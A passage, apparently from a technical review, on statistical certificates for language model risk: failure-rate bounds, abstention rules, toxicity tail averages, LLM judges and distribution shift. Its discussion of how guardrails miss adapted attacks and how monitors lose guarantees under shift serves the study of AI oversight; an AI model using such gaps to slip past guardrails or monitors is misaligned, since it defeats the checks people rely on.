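The experiments covered six models, eight datasets and up to six confidence scores, with limits on the average loss from 0.05 to 0.20, at 90% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of the 716 combinations, the empirical Bernstein inequality certified 72, and a betting test like those used for monitoring certified 80. Almost all the successes came from tasks where the loss varied little. On one set of factual questions, the models' average error rate was about 80%, and no method certified any combination even at a limit of 0.20.

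These certificates bound the mean loss, which is CVaR at p = 1. For questions with one right answer, the mean loss is the error rate among released answers. For tasks with partial credit, if the mean loss is at most 0.10, then at most about 11% of released outputs can have a loss above 0.9.

The impossibility result is a severe constraint on error-prone tasks but a weak one when failures are rare. If a system fails in 1% of uses and the limit is one in a million, the formula requires it to withhold only about 1% of its answers. Finding those answers is hard, and so is collecting enough data to show that the filter catches nearly all of them.

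### Certificates that count failures

Much of the other recent work uses the Clopper–Pearson bound or a similar bound on a failure rate. *COIN* (2025) bounds the error rate on the questions a model chooses to answer. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the risk of unsafe output from a model with a guardrail (a filter that checks text as the model produces it).

The certified error rates are high. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) lets a model answer alone only when its stated confidence is above a certified cut-off. With the error limit at 20%, three pairs of model and test set qualified. The best was Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, a set of school science questions. It answered 99.8% of the questions, and 8.1% of its answers were wrong. No pair qualified with the limit at 10%, even though Qwen2.5-14B's measured error rate on ARC was below that.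 The gap between the measured and certified rates comes from the limited sample and the correction for trying many cut-offs.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) certifies rules for when a model should decline to answer. One rule for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, made no errors of one kind in 41 cases and six errors of another kind in 22. The rule passed because the resulting upper bounds on the error rates, 0.07 and 0.47, were below the limits of 0.15 and 0.50. The guarantee is valid but of limited use, because it allows for the second kind of error in almost half of the relevant cases.

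Some failure rates apply only to a subset of uses. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the share of malicious inputs that a guardrail misses. Multiplying that bound by the share of inputs that are malicious gives a rate per use. If a guardrail misses at most 5% of attacks and one input in 1,000 is an attack, at most one use in 20,000 is a missed attack. Bounding a low rate this way takes fewer test inputs, because the tester can draw attacks on purpose instead of waiting for them. But the 5% holds only for attacks like those in the sample, and attackers can change both their methods and the number of attacks.

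Other work concerns a single prompt. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the probability that a model's answer to that prompt contains a fabrication. The guarantee holds only if repeated answers are independent, which they may not be when the randomness setting is very low or the answers share computation. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also compute lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer. Simply counting harmful answers gives a lower bound of zero when none appears, so their algorithm first searches the continuations most likely to lead to harm. A positive lower bound can refute, but not support, a claim that a model is safe.

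*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates much smaller probabilities, around one in 10,000, with only 500 samples per query. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence by counting would take about 30,000 answers, all harmless. The paper uses importance sampling, in which the researchers alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweight the results. This gives an estimate without a certified upper bound, and the estimate could be far too low if the altered model rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original can give.

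### What does an average toxicity score mean?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scores often have no interpretable scale. In their example, a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 might be very toxic at work but acceptable in historical research. They add that the reward scores used to train chatbots reflect only which of two answers people prefer, not by how much.

If a score only ranks answers, a CVaR of 0.15 over the worst 10% of prompts does not correspond to a fixed amount of harm. One filter might have a loss of 0.15 on all of those prompts, while another has a loss of 1 on 1.5% of all prompts and 0 on the rest. Both have the same CVaR, but if harm is proportional to the square of the score, the second filter's average harm over the worst 10% is almost seven times the first's.

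The average itself has a meaning on one reading, in which each score is the share of people who object. The public comment dataset that Chen and colleagues use to train their automatic scores has labels from up to ten people per comment. If each person marks a comment as toxic or not, the average label is that share. A CVaR of 0.15 on such labels would mean that a randomly chosen person has a 15% chance of objecting to a randomly chosen item from the worst 10%. This measures agreement rather than severity, because ten people may all object to a crude insult while only four recognise a veiled threat, even if the threat is more serious.

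However, the experiment didn't collect such judgements from people. Its "human" scores come from Detoxify, and its automated scores from versions of Detoxify retrained on a biased sample. The experiment fairly tests the calibration method, but it doesn't show that people would find the filtered answers acceptable.

The toxicity classifier can even rank answers wrongly. For the prompt that Zollo and colleagues selected, it placed at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity a harmless answer explaining that a honky tonk is a type of country music bar, perhaps because of the word "honky". A certificate based on its scores may count harmless answers as failures, which is cautious, but the classifier may also miss harm in polite language.

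### The distance to one in a million

A failure rate of 1.7% is about 17,000 times one in a million. The choice of tail share explains little of this gap. Even if none of the 6,000 calibration prompts had produced a failure, counting would have certified a rate no lower than 0.05%, which is 500 times one in a million. Certifying a rate of one in a million by counting takes about three million failure-free uses.

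The task is harder for a tail average on a toxicity scale. For pc/0.9 to be at most one in a million, pc must be at most 0.0000009. With a DKW band and a ceiling of 1, pc is never below ε, and making ε that small takes about 1.8 trillion responses. The empirical Bernstein inequality would need about ten million responses, all scoring exactly 0. For plain failure rates, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certificates for AI regulation based on Hoeffding's inequality instead of exact counting. It concedes that developers might have to abandon models that are safe enough but fail the test.

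Collecting three million responses from a language model is feasible, but scoring them accurately is harder. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) studies tests in which another language model judges the answers. Let q be the true failure rate, t the share of failures that the judge flags and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports a failure rate of

tq + f(1−q).

Suppose the judge flags 90% of real failures (t = 0.9) and 1% of acceptable answers (f = 0.01). A model that never fails then appears to fail in 1% of uses, and a model that fails once in a million uses appears to fail in 1.000089%. To tell them apart from the judge's verdicts alone, the tester would have to know f to within about 0.000001. People could instead recheck every flagged answer, about 30,000 in three million, but they would still need evidence that the judge flags most real failures, including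 kinds too rare to appear in the judge's own test set.

### When use differs from the test

Chen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only prompts from the same population as the calibration data. Zollo and colleagues set the same condition and also require that the model run at the same randomness setting in deployment as in testing, that nobody change the model unnoticed, and that the score measure quality accurately. They warn that the guarantee does not protect each individual user.

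The condition on prompts matters in practice. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* reports that when cut-offs chosen on ARC were applied to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose to 49.6%, against a limit of 20%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 30.8%. Kotte moved cut-offs between datasets in 16 cases, and the released answers broke the limit in 14.

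A tester who has unscored examples from the new setting can sometimes adjust the bound. Zollo and colleagues had 40,000 scored answers to ordinary queries and about 39,000 unscored queries from people trying to provoke harmful answers. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, kept mainly the ordinary queries that resembled the hostile ones, and widened the band to allow for errors in the classifier's weights. The resulting bound on median toxicity was 0.0154 at 90% confidence. The measured median was 0.00083, which is below the adjusted bound but slightly above the unadjusted bound of 0.00078.

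The adjustment worked, but the new bound was almost 19 times the measured value and covered only the median, so half of the answers to hostile queries had no limit. The bound also assumes that the same query has the same distribution of losses in both settings. Zollo and colleagues see no clear way to offer a useful bound without data from the new setting.

Another option is to update the cut-off during use. Kotte reports that an adaptive rule also failed in 14 of the 16 transfers, but this result is hard to interpret because the rule as printed lowers the cut-off after a bad result, which would release more answers rather than fewer. A separate monitor that received the loss on every output, including withheld ones, stayed within the limit in all 16. Kotte proves that if conditions can change arbitrarily and a system receives the loss only for answers it releases, no rule that ever releases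 an answer can guarantee the limit. Guaranteeing it therefore requires scoring some withheld answers throughout use.
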